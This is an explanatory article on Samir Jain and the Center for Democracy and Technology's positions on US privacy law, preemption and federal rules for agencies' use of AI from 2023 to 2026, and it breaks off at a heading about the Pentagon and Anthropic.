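# Samir Jain and the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance and civil liberties

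## Who Samir Jain is and how US rules on AI are made

Samir Jain is an American lawyer and the vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. He worked on internet law and cybersecurity before turning to artificial intelligence, and since 2023 he has presented CDT's case on AI to both chambers of Congress. Much of that case concerns who should make the rules and what legal force they should have, so it is hard to follow without knowing roughly how US rules are made.

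### From internet law to CDT

Jain earned a science degree at Stanford and a law degree at Harvard, then began his career as a communications lawyer. The International Institute of Communications' speaker biography, *Samir Jain*, credits him with a lead role in litigating *Zeran v. America Online*. In that case, a federal appeals court held in 1997 that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post. He has since argued for more liability. Jain (2023), in *Statement of Samir Jain*, told senators that the prospect of liability gives AI companies a reason to prevent harm. The two positions can be consistent, since Section 230 concerns what users post and the statement mostly concerned harm from a company's own system.

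Under President Obama, Jain was associate deputy attorney general at the Justice Department and senior director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy across agencies. His work there covered encryption, the defense of critical infrastructure, the response to serious cyber incidents and talks with other governments. According to the same biography, he was a primary architect of the presidential directive on how agencies coordinate after a cyberattack and had a key role in the executive order that authorized sanctions on foreign hackers. He therefore has experience with the kinds of presidential instruments he now assesses. "Primary architect" is probably a self-description, because much of the biography's wording also appears in the American University Washington College of Law's *Samir Jain*, which suggests that both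 pages draw on a text from Jain or CDT.

He was also a partner at two large law firms, WilmerHale and Jones Day. He worked at Jones Day after his time in government, according to IAPP's *Samir Jain*, a profile on the site of a privacy professionals' association. He advised companies on data breaches and privacy compliance and handled investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and by state attorneys general. He later asked Congress to write a privacy law that the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Samir Jain* also lists AI regulation among his subjects in private practice.

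CDT's tax filings, which the news organization ProPublica collects in *Center For Democracy And Technology*, first list Jain for 2021, as director of policy, and give his current title from 2023. He leads CDT's policy advocacy and, with the chief executive, manages its core policy teams. He shapes the policy agenda, oversees the work on it, and represents CDT before lawmakers, regulators, companies and the press.

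### What CDT does and who pays for it

Jerry Berman, a former head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded CDT with four colleagues in December 1994. He was responding to a new law that required telephone companies to keep their networks open to government wiretaps. CDT's first concern was therefore government surveillance, and data collection by companies became another. Jain's 2023 statement describes its mission as protecting users' civil rights, civil liberties and democratic values in the digital age. CDT also has an office in Brussels, and in 2023 it set up an AI Governance Lab to work on bias and safety in AI models.

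CDT tries to influence policy most visibly through testimony. In April 2024, Jain testified about privacy before a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Samir C. Jain*, 2024). He endorsed one privacy bill in detail and urged members to vote for another, which would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain. CDT also files written comments on proposed regulations, which US law usually requires agencies to accept from the public. In court, it files briefs supporting one side or, less often, sues. It filed a brief in 2012 defending federal net neutrality rules, and in 2020 it sued the Trump administration over an executive order aimed at social media companies. A court dismissed that suit for lack of jurisdiction.

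Press statements are quicker and cheaper to produce. In 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the White House budget office's final guidance on how agencies use AI in a statement on its home page. Other work happens out of public view. The MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *Center for Democracy and Technology*, mentions that the group works directly with companies to improve their policies and products.

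Some of those companies also pay for CDT's work. On its own funding page, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Financials*, CDT reports an income of $10.5 million for 2024, in unaudited figures:

| Source of income, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foundations | $5,832,748 |
| Corporations | $2,547,215 |
| Events | $1,071,597 |
| Court-directed settlement money and other income | $780,828 |
| Individuals | $303,533 |

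The tax filing for the same year shows a somewhat higher total, $11.3 million. Google and Meta each gave $500,000 or more. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Corporate funding is listed as about 24% of income, but the industry's share may be higher, because CDT does not say who paid for the events and its largest donors include the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Meta's chief executive and his wife. Foundations with no such tie are also large supporters. In 2026, the MacArthur Foundation awarded CDT $900,000 over three years for general operations as it continues its work on AI.

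CDT has had corporate funding from the start, with AT&T, Apple and Microsoft among the companies that helped launch it. Critics emphasize this funding. InfluenceWatch's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, a profile from a conservative research group, cites six-figure gifts from Amazon, Apple and Facebook on the 2016 tax return, when CDT's total revenue was $4.9 million.

CDT says its donors have no influence or control over its projects or priorities. A list of donors can't show whether that is true. Jain's testimony is better evidence, and it counts against the claim that donors dictate CDT's positions. In 2024 he asked Congress for a data minimization rule, under which a company may collect and use only the data needed for the product or service requested, or for another listed purpose. Such a rule would reduce the data available for targeted advertising, the main business of CDT's two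 biggest corporate donors. Influence over which subjects CDT takes up, or how hard it presses them, would be much harder to detect.

### Whose words are whose

Only the words Jain signs or speaks count as his, because he oversees much of what CDT publishes but may never have made the arguments in it himself. A CDT comment, brief or press release without his name is CDT's, even where his teams wrote it. Statements by other members of staff, including the chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, are their own. *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) brought three advocates together after the November elections. Givens was the guest from CDT, and her remarks there are not evidence of Jain's opinions.

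Jain testifies as an officer of CDT and often writes "we", so his personal views are hard to separate from CDT's. His testimony and signed writing show the position he was prepared to defend in public for his employer. It is unknown whether his own views go further or less far.

### Five kinds of rule

A **statute** is a law that Congress passes and the president signs. It can bind companies, individuals and the government, and a new president cannot repeal it. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

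Statutes last because they are hard to pass. Jain reminded the House in 2024 that a privacy bill had cleared committee by a large majority two years earlier but never came to a floor vote. Passing a statute will still be difficult in the Congress that meets in January 2027, which will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. An AI statute will therefore need some Republican votes and, in practice, President Trump's signature.

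An **executive order** is a presidential instruction to federal agencies that takes effect without a vote. It reaches private companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them. The sanctions order that Jain helped to develop could freeze foreign hackers' assets because Congress had passed a law on economic emergencies decades earlier. The best-known executive order on AI is the one President Biden issued in October 2023. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues recall in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (2025) that his administration presented it as a set of new standards for safety, privacy and civil rights. Most of it assigned tasks to agencies. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In 2021, Biden had revoked the social media order that CDT had failed to overturn in court.

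The **budget office memorandum** is one level down. The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House, oversees agencies' spending and management and can tell them how to run their operations. In March 2024 it issued the AI guidance that CDT welcomed, which required agencies to apply safeguards before using AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. Such a memorandum binds only the government, but it can affect companies that sell to an agency, because the agency may write the conditions into its contracts. A new president's budget office can replace the memorandum, as Trump's did in April 2025.

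**Enforcement of existing law** requires no new rule. Jain said in a 2023 statement that civil rights laws, the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and ordinary grounds for a lawsuit such as fraud and defamation still apply when AI is involved. He added that people harmed by an AI system may not know that anyone used one, and so may never bring a claim. Enforcement also depends on the president's appointees, who decide when to use the law on unfair practices even though he cannot repeal it. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr settled and accepted a binding order. In December 2025 the FTC, by then under Trump's appointees, set that order aside, although neither the statute nor the facts about the tool's past had changed.

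**State law** binds companies that do business in the state, wherever they are based. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that placed duties on those who build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, calls it the first comprehensive state law on AI. A president cannot revoke a state law, but the state legislature can change it, a court can strike it down, and Congress can override it.

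### Preemption

Lawyers call that last possibility preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Its effect depends on how Congress writes the federal law. Suppose that Congress requires every employer to tell job applicants when software ranks their applications, and that one state already requires this but also gives rejected applicants the right to have a person review their applications.

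If Congress has set a minimum, the state law stays fully in force. Employers there must give notice and offer the second look, and other states may add duties of their own. If Congress has set a maximum, applicants in that state keep the notice but lose the right to a second look, while applicants in states that had no law gain the notice. A company that hires nationwide then has one set of duties instead of fifty. But no state can act on a problem that Congress failed to foresee, and Congress may take years to return to the subject.

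Preemption can therefore leave people better or worse protected, depending on how strong the federal rule is and what laws the states already had or were about to pass. This question was already part of the 2024 privacy debate. In *The American Privacy Rights Act Puts People in Control of Their Data*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee promoted its bill partly by saying it would end the "patchwork of state laws".

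A president has far weaker tools than Congress for overriding state laws. Travis Hall of CDT told the *New York Times*, "The president cannot pre-empt state laws through an executive order, full stop," a remark CDT reprinted in a December 2025 newsletter. Hall is right about the order itself, but a president can still direct the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court. A judge can then strike down the law only if it conflicts with the Constitution or a law Congress has already passed.

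## 2023 and 2024: Biden's AI order and the case for a federal privacy law

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, nine days before Jain made his case for privacy legislation to the Senate. The order was unusually broad. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies.

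The order mainly required developers to report on their models, and they did not need permission to release them. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which researchers believed was more than any model had used at the time. A company building such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its defenses against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm.

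Biden's order required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and gave the White House budget office 150 days to write guidance, which the office issued in March 2024. The order's privacy section, which placed no duties on companies, required agencies to inventory the personal data they buy and gave NIST, the government's standards institute, a year to write guidelines on a technique called differential privacy.

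In Digiday's *Biden’s new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*, Jain called an executive order "somewhat limited" by definition and said it was important for Congress to act. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted neither the order nor action by Congress. It told The Washington Times (2023) that it preferred better enforcement of existing laws to Biden's policy. Jain agreed that existing laws applied to AI but thought they left gaps, above all in privacy.

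### The harms Jain described to the Senate

On November 8, at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, Jain asked for a law that would move the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to the companies that profit from their data. He said companies already gathered personal data to target advertising, and training AI gave them another reason to do it. They could take the data from public websites, buy it, or reuse what their own customers had given them, often without considering privacy. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet and built a system that can identify almost anyone. Such collections attract hackers, and foreign governments can buy data on Americans to train their own models.

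Jain also expected AI to make manipulation more personal. He gave the hypothetical example of a system that detects that someone is researching weight loss and shows them advertisements for dangerous drugs or extreme diets, without anyone at the company knowing how it happened.

His evidence on biased decisions was firmer. Xerox had found that employees who lived far from the office quit sooner, and a company could use that finding to screen applicants. But the workers with long commutes came from poorer neighborhoods, so Xerox adopted a policy of ignoring commuting time because screening on it would have been systematically discriminatory. The example shows that a useful prediction from ordinary data can discriminate. It also shows a limit of data minimization. An employer needs its workers' addresses anyway, so a rule against collecting unnecessary data would not have prevented this screening,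 and only a rule about how the company used the addresses could have.

Chatbots can also memorize personal details from their training data and repeat them to strangers. Users reveal more in a prompt than in a web search, including symptoms and money troubles. Samsung banned ChatGPT in 2023 after employees pasted confidential source code into it.

Jain preferred a comprehensive privacy law. If Congress passed only an AI law, he wanted it to include at least:

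- data minimization;
- stronger protection for sensitive data such as biometric, genetic and location data;
- a ban on targeted advertising to known minors, and a right for everyone else to opt out of it;
- a ban on collecting or using data in discriminatory ways;
- a national registry of data brokers (companies that gather personal data, often without dealing with the people concerned, and sell it), with one place to request deletion;
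- a check, in any required audit of an AI system, on how the company minimized its training data and tested for bias.

He overstated the case when he told senators that a privacy law would not curb AI innovation. Any effective data minimization rule would keep some data from developers, and he did not say whether training a general-purpose model could ever count as necessary to a service a customer had requested. His better argument was that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust it.

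### Why he rejected consent for training data

Most US privacy practice rests on notice and consent, in which a company publishes a policy, the user agrees to it, and the company may then use the data. Jain opposed making each person's consent the main privacy protection for training data, for two reasons.

One problem is that opt-in data can misrepresent the population. Suppose a town has 1,000 older and 1,000 younger residents, and 400 of the older and 800 of the younger agree to share their medical records. Older people are half of the town but only a third of the data, so a model trained on it will probably serve them worse. An opt-out system has the same flaw if some groups opt out more than others.

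The other reason is that consent has already failed online. People don't read privacy policies, and Jain later told the House that reading every policy they encounter in a year would take hundreds of hours. People who refuse often have to go without the service. A consent box for AI training would probably work no better.

He proposed putting duties on developers instead. They should leave out sources known to contain a lot of identifiable information, along with especially sensitive material such as biometric data. They could use automated tools to remove names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, though he warned that these tools work less well on unusual formats and less common languages. They could also train on synthetic data, which imitates the statistical patterns of real records, and should test finished models for leaks.

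Jain did not discuss a drawback of this approach, which is that people who don't want to be in a training set cannot refuse, however careful the developer is. His request to Congress was also softer than his language about obligations. He asked it to support research and standards, and to "consider whether" laws should require such steps, particularly in health and finance.

### The HIV example and differential privacy

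To show what testing should look for, Jain described a model that recommends HIV treatments. An attacker could use a membership inference attack to work out that a particular man's record was in the training data, and so learn that he is HIV-positive.

The attacker might know the man's age, blood test results and other illnesses, but not his HIV status. He could enter those details, note how confident the model is in its recommendation, and then do the same for invented patients with nearly identical details. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so if this one is much more confident about the real man, his record was probably in the training data. The attack doesn't require the model to print his name, and deleting names from the training data would not have protected him.

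Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. Jain described it as adding noise to the training process, so that the finished model depends very little on any one person. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomized training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

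Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the man's record as without it. The same limit applies in reverse, because D and D′ can be swapped. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection.

Jain gave no numbers, but an example shows what the formula guarantees. If the attacker starts out 50% sure that the man is in the data, his odds are 1 to 1. With ε at 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so nothing he learns from the model can raise them above 1.105 to 1, a probability of about 52.5%. With ε at 1 the maximum is 73%, and with ε at 5 it is above 99%, which is hardly any protection.

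A law requiring developers to use differential privacy would therefore achieve little unless someone also limited ε. The NIST guidelines that Biden ordered were meant to help agencies judge differential privacy guarantees. The noise added for privacy also makes a model less accurate, often most for small groups, because the model has fewer examples of them to learn from. Jain wanted training data to be both private and representative, and these two aims conflict here.

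### Who pays when AI does harm

Jain wanted liability to compensate people as well as deter harm. He did not think Congress needed to invent a new system, but he saw gaps in existing law. One was the difficulty of discovering that a company had used AI. Another was that some developers and deployers can argue that civil rights and consumer laws do not apply to them, because they do not look like the employers, lenders and landlords those laws traditionally cover.

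A generative AI product may also involve four parties: the compiler of the training data, the creator of the model, the developer of an application built on it, and the business that offers the application to the public. If a clinic's chatbot reveals one patient's diagnosis to another, the compiler may have included medical files that didn't belong in the training data, or the model's creator may have skipped tests for memorization. The application's developer may also have connected the chatbot to live patient records without access controls, or the clinic may have switched off controls that the developer had included.

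Jain answered that liability should depend on factors such as what caused the harm and who was best placed to take reasonable steps against it. These are sensible considerations for courts and legislators, but they are not yet a rule. An injured patient would still need evidence held by four different companies. Jain had named this lack of information as a problem but proposed no specific duty to hand over the evidence. He asked Congress to examine how well existing laws work and add to them where needed.

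### The American Privacy Rights Act

Five months later, in April 2024, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which gave Jain a specific bill to support. He and five other witnesses testified on it to a House subcommittee on April 17. According to *Strong Bipartisan Commitment to Pass Comprehensive Federal Privacy and Security Legislation Continues*, an account of the hearing by the think tank R Street, all six agreed that APRA was the best chance of passing a comprehensive federal privacy law.

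Jain considered data minimization the central reform. It would make companies justify their use of data instead of relying on users' consent. Consent would remain as an extra safeguard for transfers of sensitive data.

The draft's civil rights section would also have barred companies from using data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, religion or disability. Large data holders would have had to disclose how they designed their algorithms and what they had done to reduce harm. The Xerox case illustrates the need for this kind of rule.

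Jain cited a 2013 Senate report that found data brokers sold lists of consumers under labels such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Suffering Seniors". Brokers had also used data on people with Alzheimer's disease to build lists of likely victims for scams. APRA would have created a public registry where people could tell all brokers at once to stop collecting data about them.

He defended enforcement at three levels. The FTC had the expertise but could not watch the whole market. State attorneys general could add investigators and local knowledge. A private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for an agency, would cover cases that officials lacked the money or will to pursue.

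Jain also wanted changes to the draft. The registry let people stop future collection with one request, but they still had to ask each broker separately to delete existing data. He wanted a single request to cover deletion too. He objected to fully exempting credit reporting agencies from the do-not-collect rule. He asked for clear definitions of the different kinds of advertising, for some of the draft's duties to apply to government contractors, and for stronger protection of children, such as the 2022 privacy bill's ban on targeted advertising to anyone under 17.

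### Children, speech and age checks

Jain wanted those protections for children to cover data, not speech. The same hearing covered the Kids Online Safety Act, and he warned against any version that would restrict content the government considers harmful to minors. He argued that teenagers in abusive homes may need that information, and that in some states 16-year-olds can work, marry and make their own medical decisions. Researchers also disagree about which content does harm, so officials would end up making political choices about lawful speech.

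Jain also objected to age verification. To find out which users are children, a service has to check everyone, which can mean collecting driver's licenses it would not otherwise see. Adults without current identification, including many immigrants and people on low incomes, could lose access. APRA risked encouraging these checks because it treated children's data as sensitive and did not excuse a company that had no idea a user was a child, so the safest course would be to verify every user's age. Jain asked for a knowledge standard, under which the extra duties would apply only if a company knew, or had reason to know, that a user was a minor. The best argument against such a standard is that it can reward companies for not looking closely at who their users are.

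His privacy argument has held up better than his constitutional one, which relied partly on a 1997 Supreme Court decision that struck down restrictions on indecent material online. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for social media or general information.

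### Objections from business and privacy groups

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, sent its *US Chamber APRA Letter* (2024) to the subcommittee on the day Jain testified. It opposed the draft for two main reasons. It said that private lawsuits lead to expensive settlements that mostly benefit lawyers, and that different courts would read the law differently. Jain's case for a private right to sue answers part of this. He argued that agencies will never have the staff to pursue every violation, and that Americans can already sue under consumer, civil rights and labor laws. He did not address the complaint about costly suits where nobody was harmed, beyond noting that APRA's private right was limited.

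The Chamber also complained that APRA would not create a single national standard. The draft preempted only state rules "covered by" its provisions, a phrase the Supreme Court reads more narrowly than "related to". If Congress regulated how companies collect fingerprints but not how long they keep them, a state limit on storage might survive under "covered by" but would probably be preempted under "related to". The draft also preserved several kinds of state law, including remedies under Illinois's biometric privacy act.

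Privacy advocates had the opposite worry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) praised APRA's minimization rule but preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. Maryland had passed a strong privacy law that same month. As a compromise, EPIC proposed a waiver modeled on the Clean Air Act's, which would exempt a state from preemption if it showed that its own law protected people better.

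In his written testimony, Jain did not address either side's arguments on preemption. He said a federal law would create certainty for businesses, but he did not say how much state law he would give up in exchange. This is the largest gap in his case for APRA, because the bill's value to people in Maryland or California depended on how much state law it would preempt.

### How APRA ended and what replaced it

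The subcommittee approved the draft in May 2024. In June, the bill's sponsors removed the civil rights section, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*. They also removed the right to opt out of important decisions made by algorithm. The Chamber had attacked the draft's AI provisions in its April letter. CDT joined more than 50 groups in asking the committee to postpone its vote and restore the civil rights protections.

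The committee was due to take up the bill on June 27, but a staff member announced two minutes before the start that the meeting was off, according to Axios (2024), which called the bill "all but dead". TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* attributes the cancellation to the civil liberties groups, while Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* points to Republican opposition to private lawsuits. CyberScoop mentions both groups of critics and quotes Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, blaming the Republican leadership. Republican opposition is the more convincing explanation, since the party's leaders controlled the House and had objected to the bill. APRA had also lost some supporters when its civil rights section was dropped, and the change had not won over its opponents.

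APRA lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. On April 22, 2026, House Republicans introduced a different bill, the SECURE Data Act. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) and Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, describe a bill that departs from the one Jain endorsed on nearly every point he considered essential:

| Issue | APRA, April 2024 draft | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
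|---|---|---|
| Limit on data collection | What the requested product needs, or a listed purpose | What is reasonably necessary for purposes the company discloses |
| Discrimination | New ban on discriminatory uses of data | Restates that illegal discrimination is illegal |
| Enforcement | FTC, states and individuals | FTC and states |
| State laws preempted | Those "covered by" the act, with exceptions | Any that "relates to" its provisions |

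The first row matters most. Suppose a flashlight app records which other apps are on a phone and sells the list. The app does not need that information to work as a flashlight, so APRA would have forbidden the practice unless it served a purpose listed in the bill. Under the 2026 bill, the company could probably continue if it disclosed the purpose, until the user found the setting and opted out of the sale.

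Eric Null, who runs CDT's privacy project, wrote that companies must already keep the promises in their privacy policies, so the new limit would change nothing. He also read the bill's exemption for internal research to develop or improve a product as covering AI training, the subject on which Jain had pressed the Senate hardest. Jain did not sign the article. EPIC's deputy director, Fitzgerald (2026), told the House that the bill set a weaker standard than the weakest state law.

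Supporters answer that many Americans have no privacy law. Twenty-two states had one in June 2026, and the bill would give people elsewhere the right to correct and delete their data and to refuse its sale. Crenshaw says in *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* that the bill takes what has worked in the states and makes it national. He also signed the Chamber's letter against APRA, and the new bill contains the broad preemption wording requested in that letter.

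At a subcommittee hearing on the bill on June 3, two Republicans shared the doubts about consent. One of them, Cliff Bentz of Oregon, said he scrolls past privacy policies and clicks "yes". Congress has since given more attention to children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports a June agreement that included privacy and data broker provisions. In September a House subcommittee set aside a proposed social media ban for children and advanced a consent requirement instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

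As of December 2026, the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and those on the House committee have already criticized the SECURE Data Act for its weak data minimization rule and sweeping preemption of state laws.

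## 2024 to 2026: limits on the government's own use of AI

Jain's April 2024 testimony was mostly about companies, but he also named two gaps involving the government. Agencies could buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant or other legal process to get, and APRA would have exempted contractors that handle data for public bodies.

### Buying data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's location records from a phone company. Phone apps collect similar records, and brokers sell them. An agency can buy them without a judge's approval because the 1986 law on stored communications restricts what agencies can demand from communications providers and does not cover brokers.

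ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing that carries Jain's name, gives several examples of the military buying location data. X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to the US military. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years, and that its staff needed only internal approval to search it. The agency reported five approved searches in that time, so it was apparently using the data sparingly, but it had set the approval requirement itself and could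 remove it.

Location data often comes without names, but an analyst can usually work out who owns a phone from the house where it spends every night and the office where it spends every weekday. AI can do this for thousands of phones at once and combine the results with their owners' browsing records and social media posts.

Intelligence agencies read *Carpenter* narrowly. They argue that the Court did not address purchases, that intelligence work may follow different rules, and that a broker can consent to the sale of data it holds. The first point is correct, which is why Jain wanted Congress to act. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199 on the day he testified for it. The Biden White House opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That objection supports regulating brokers as well,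 as Jain wanted APRA to do, but does little to justify letting agencies buy the data. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025. CDT and the ACLU were still promoting the proposal in March 2026.

### The exemption for contractors

The draft American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) exempted government bodies and the companies that process data for them. Jain objected to exempting the companies. He wanted them to follow the agency's instructions, take only the data the job required, keep it secure and return it at the end. He also noted that the bill would not cover data brokers at all when they acted as service providers to an agency.

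A Los Angeles case that summer shows how the exemption could have worked. AllHere, a startup that had built a chatbot for the city's public schools, collapsed a few months after the launch. A former employee said the company had put students' personal details into prompts that didn't need them, shared them with other companies and processed some of them overseas. If that is true, APRA's minimization rule would probably have forbidden putting the unneeded details in prompts if the customer had been a private school, but AllHere would have been exempt because it was working for a public school district.

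The exemption had some justification, because agencies can write privacy terms into their contracts and the Privacy Act of 1974 already binds contractors that run certain federal record systems. But that act does not apply to a school district's supplier, and a contract protects students only if the district writes good terms and enforces them.

### The safeguards of 2024

The budget office's March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, covered agencies' own use of two classes of AI system. A system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision, such as one on a benefits claim, that seriously affected someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, critical infrastructure or the environment.

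Before using either kind, an agency had to assess its purpose, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions, and have people who had not developed it review it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, train the staff who used it and keep a person able to intervene. Rights-impacting systems carried further duties. The agency had to:

- check for discrimination and reduce any it found;
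- consult the groups affected;
- tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them;
- offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

An agency that could not comply by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system if compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The waiver power was a weak point because the same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

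The biggest exception covered intelligence agencies and national security systems. The Defense Intelligence Agency's phone data was therefore beyond the memorandum's reach.

### What CDT asked of the Trump administration

After revoking Biden's order, Trump told the budget office to revise the memorandum, which stayed in force until April 2025. Meanwhile, the White House invited comments on a new AI Action Plan. CDT's *AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted on March 14 in the organization's name, based its defense of the safeguards on orders from Trump's first term, a sensible approach with an administration that had just rejected Biden's. One of those orders, from 2020, had already told agencies to respect privacy and civil rights, monitor their AI systems and publish lists of them.

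CDT asked agencies to identify their high-risk systems and test them before and after deployment, including for bias. It also wanted agencies to keep their chief AI officers and to provide public notice and a right of appeal for people affected by high-risk uses. It said prosecutors should tell defendants when AI had produced evidence or a lead against them. CDT also asked NIST to continue its voluntary standards and to cover discrimination and ineffective systems as well as chemical and biological weapons.

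Agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI for 2024, about three times as many as the year before. CDT noted "with deep alarm" reports that DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, was using AI to help choose layoffs and spending cuts. It asked the administration to explain how DOGE used AI and what safeguards protected the data.

CDT argued that national security needed separate treatment because secrecy can hide abuse as well as legitimate operations. It asked agencies to review their lists of AI uses, their impact assessments and the legal memos that govern those uses for declassification. It also wanted regular reports to Congress and an independent oversight body in the executive branch with access to classified information. In January, Trump had removed the Democratic members of the existing privacy oversight board, leaving it without a quorum, so a new body would need stronger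 protection from the president.

CDT said little about procurement in the comments. It warned agencies against wasting money on "snake oil" and asked that senior officials approve purchases of especially risky national security systems, but it did not propose terms for ordinary AI contracts.

### What the 2025 memoranda kept

The budget office issued its replacements on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22 replaced a separate memorandum on buying AI from October 2024. The administration's case was that the old rules slowed agencies down and that faster adoption would improve services and save money. It said it would keep safeguards where AI had serious consequences, and it largely did:

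| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One class, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Separate duty to find and reduce discrimination | Yes | No |
| Telling people AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No |
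| Human review or appeal | Yes | Yes, where appropriate |
| Opting out | Where practicable | No |
| Waivers by the chief AI officer | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for small pilot projects | No | Yes |

If an agency uses software to flag disability claims as possible fraud, both memoranda require it to test the software and let people appeal. Under the 2025 version, the agency must still consider civil rights in its impact assessment, but it has no separate duty to check whether the software wrongly flags some groups more often. It also doesn't have to tell claimants that software contributed to a refusal. This weakens the right of appeal, because claimants who don't know about the software are unlikely to challenge it. Jain made the same point about lawsuits in 2023.

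Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the new safeguards, and national security systems remained outside them.

M-25-22 did more to address the contractor problem than CDT's comments had. It directed agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent, to avoid depending on a single supplier, and to write the safeguards for high-impact AI into contracts. It also favored American-made AI. But these terms cover only federal contracts, so they would not have helped the students in Los Angeles.

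### The July 2025 plan and "ideologically neutral" models

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan included several things CDT had asked for, such as support for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and a continuing role for the council of chief AI officers. It did not adopt independent oversight of national security AI. In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the agency's AI risk framework, which CDT had praised in its comments.

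On the same day, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. The models must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays to decommission the system.

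The order cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, which is plainly a fault in a tool that officials use for information. The administration also argued that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but may choose what it buys. The order let suppliers comply by disclosing instructions and test results, and it directed the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring them to disclose model weights.

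The second condition is the difficult one. The order describes DEI as a destructive ideology and uses it as the example of dogma, so a supplier could reasonably conclude that officials will look for bias in one direction. Neutrality is also no easier to measure than fairness, and CDT had warned in March that different ways of measuring a quality such as fairness lead to different conclusions about the same system. A cautious supplier may therefore change its model for all its customers to avoid a dispute with the government.

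### The Pentagon and Anthropic

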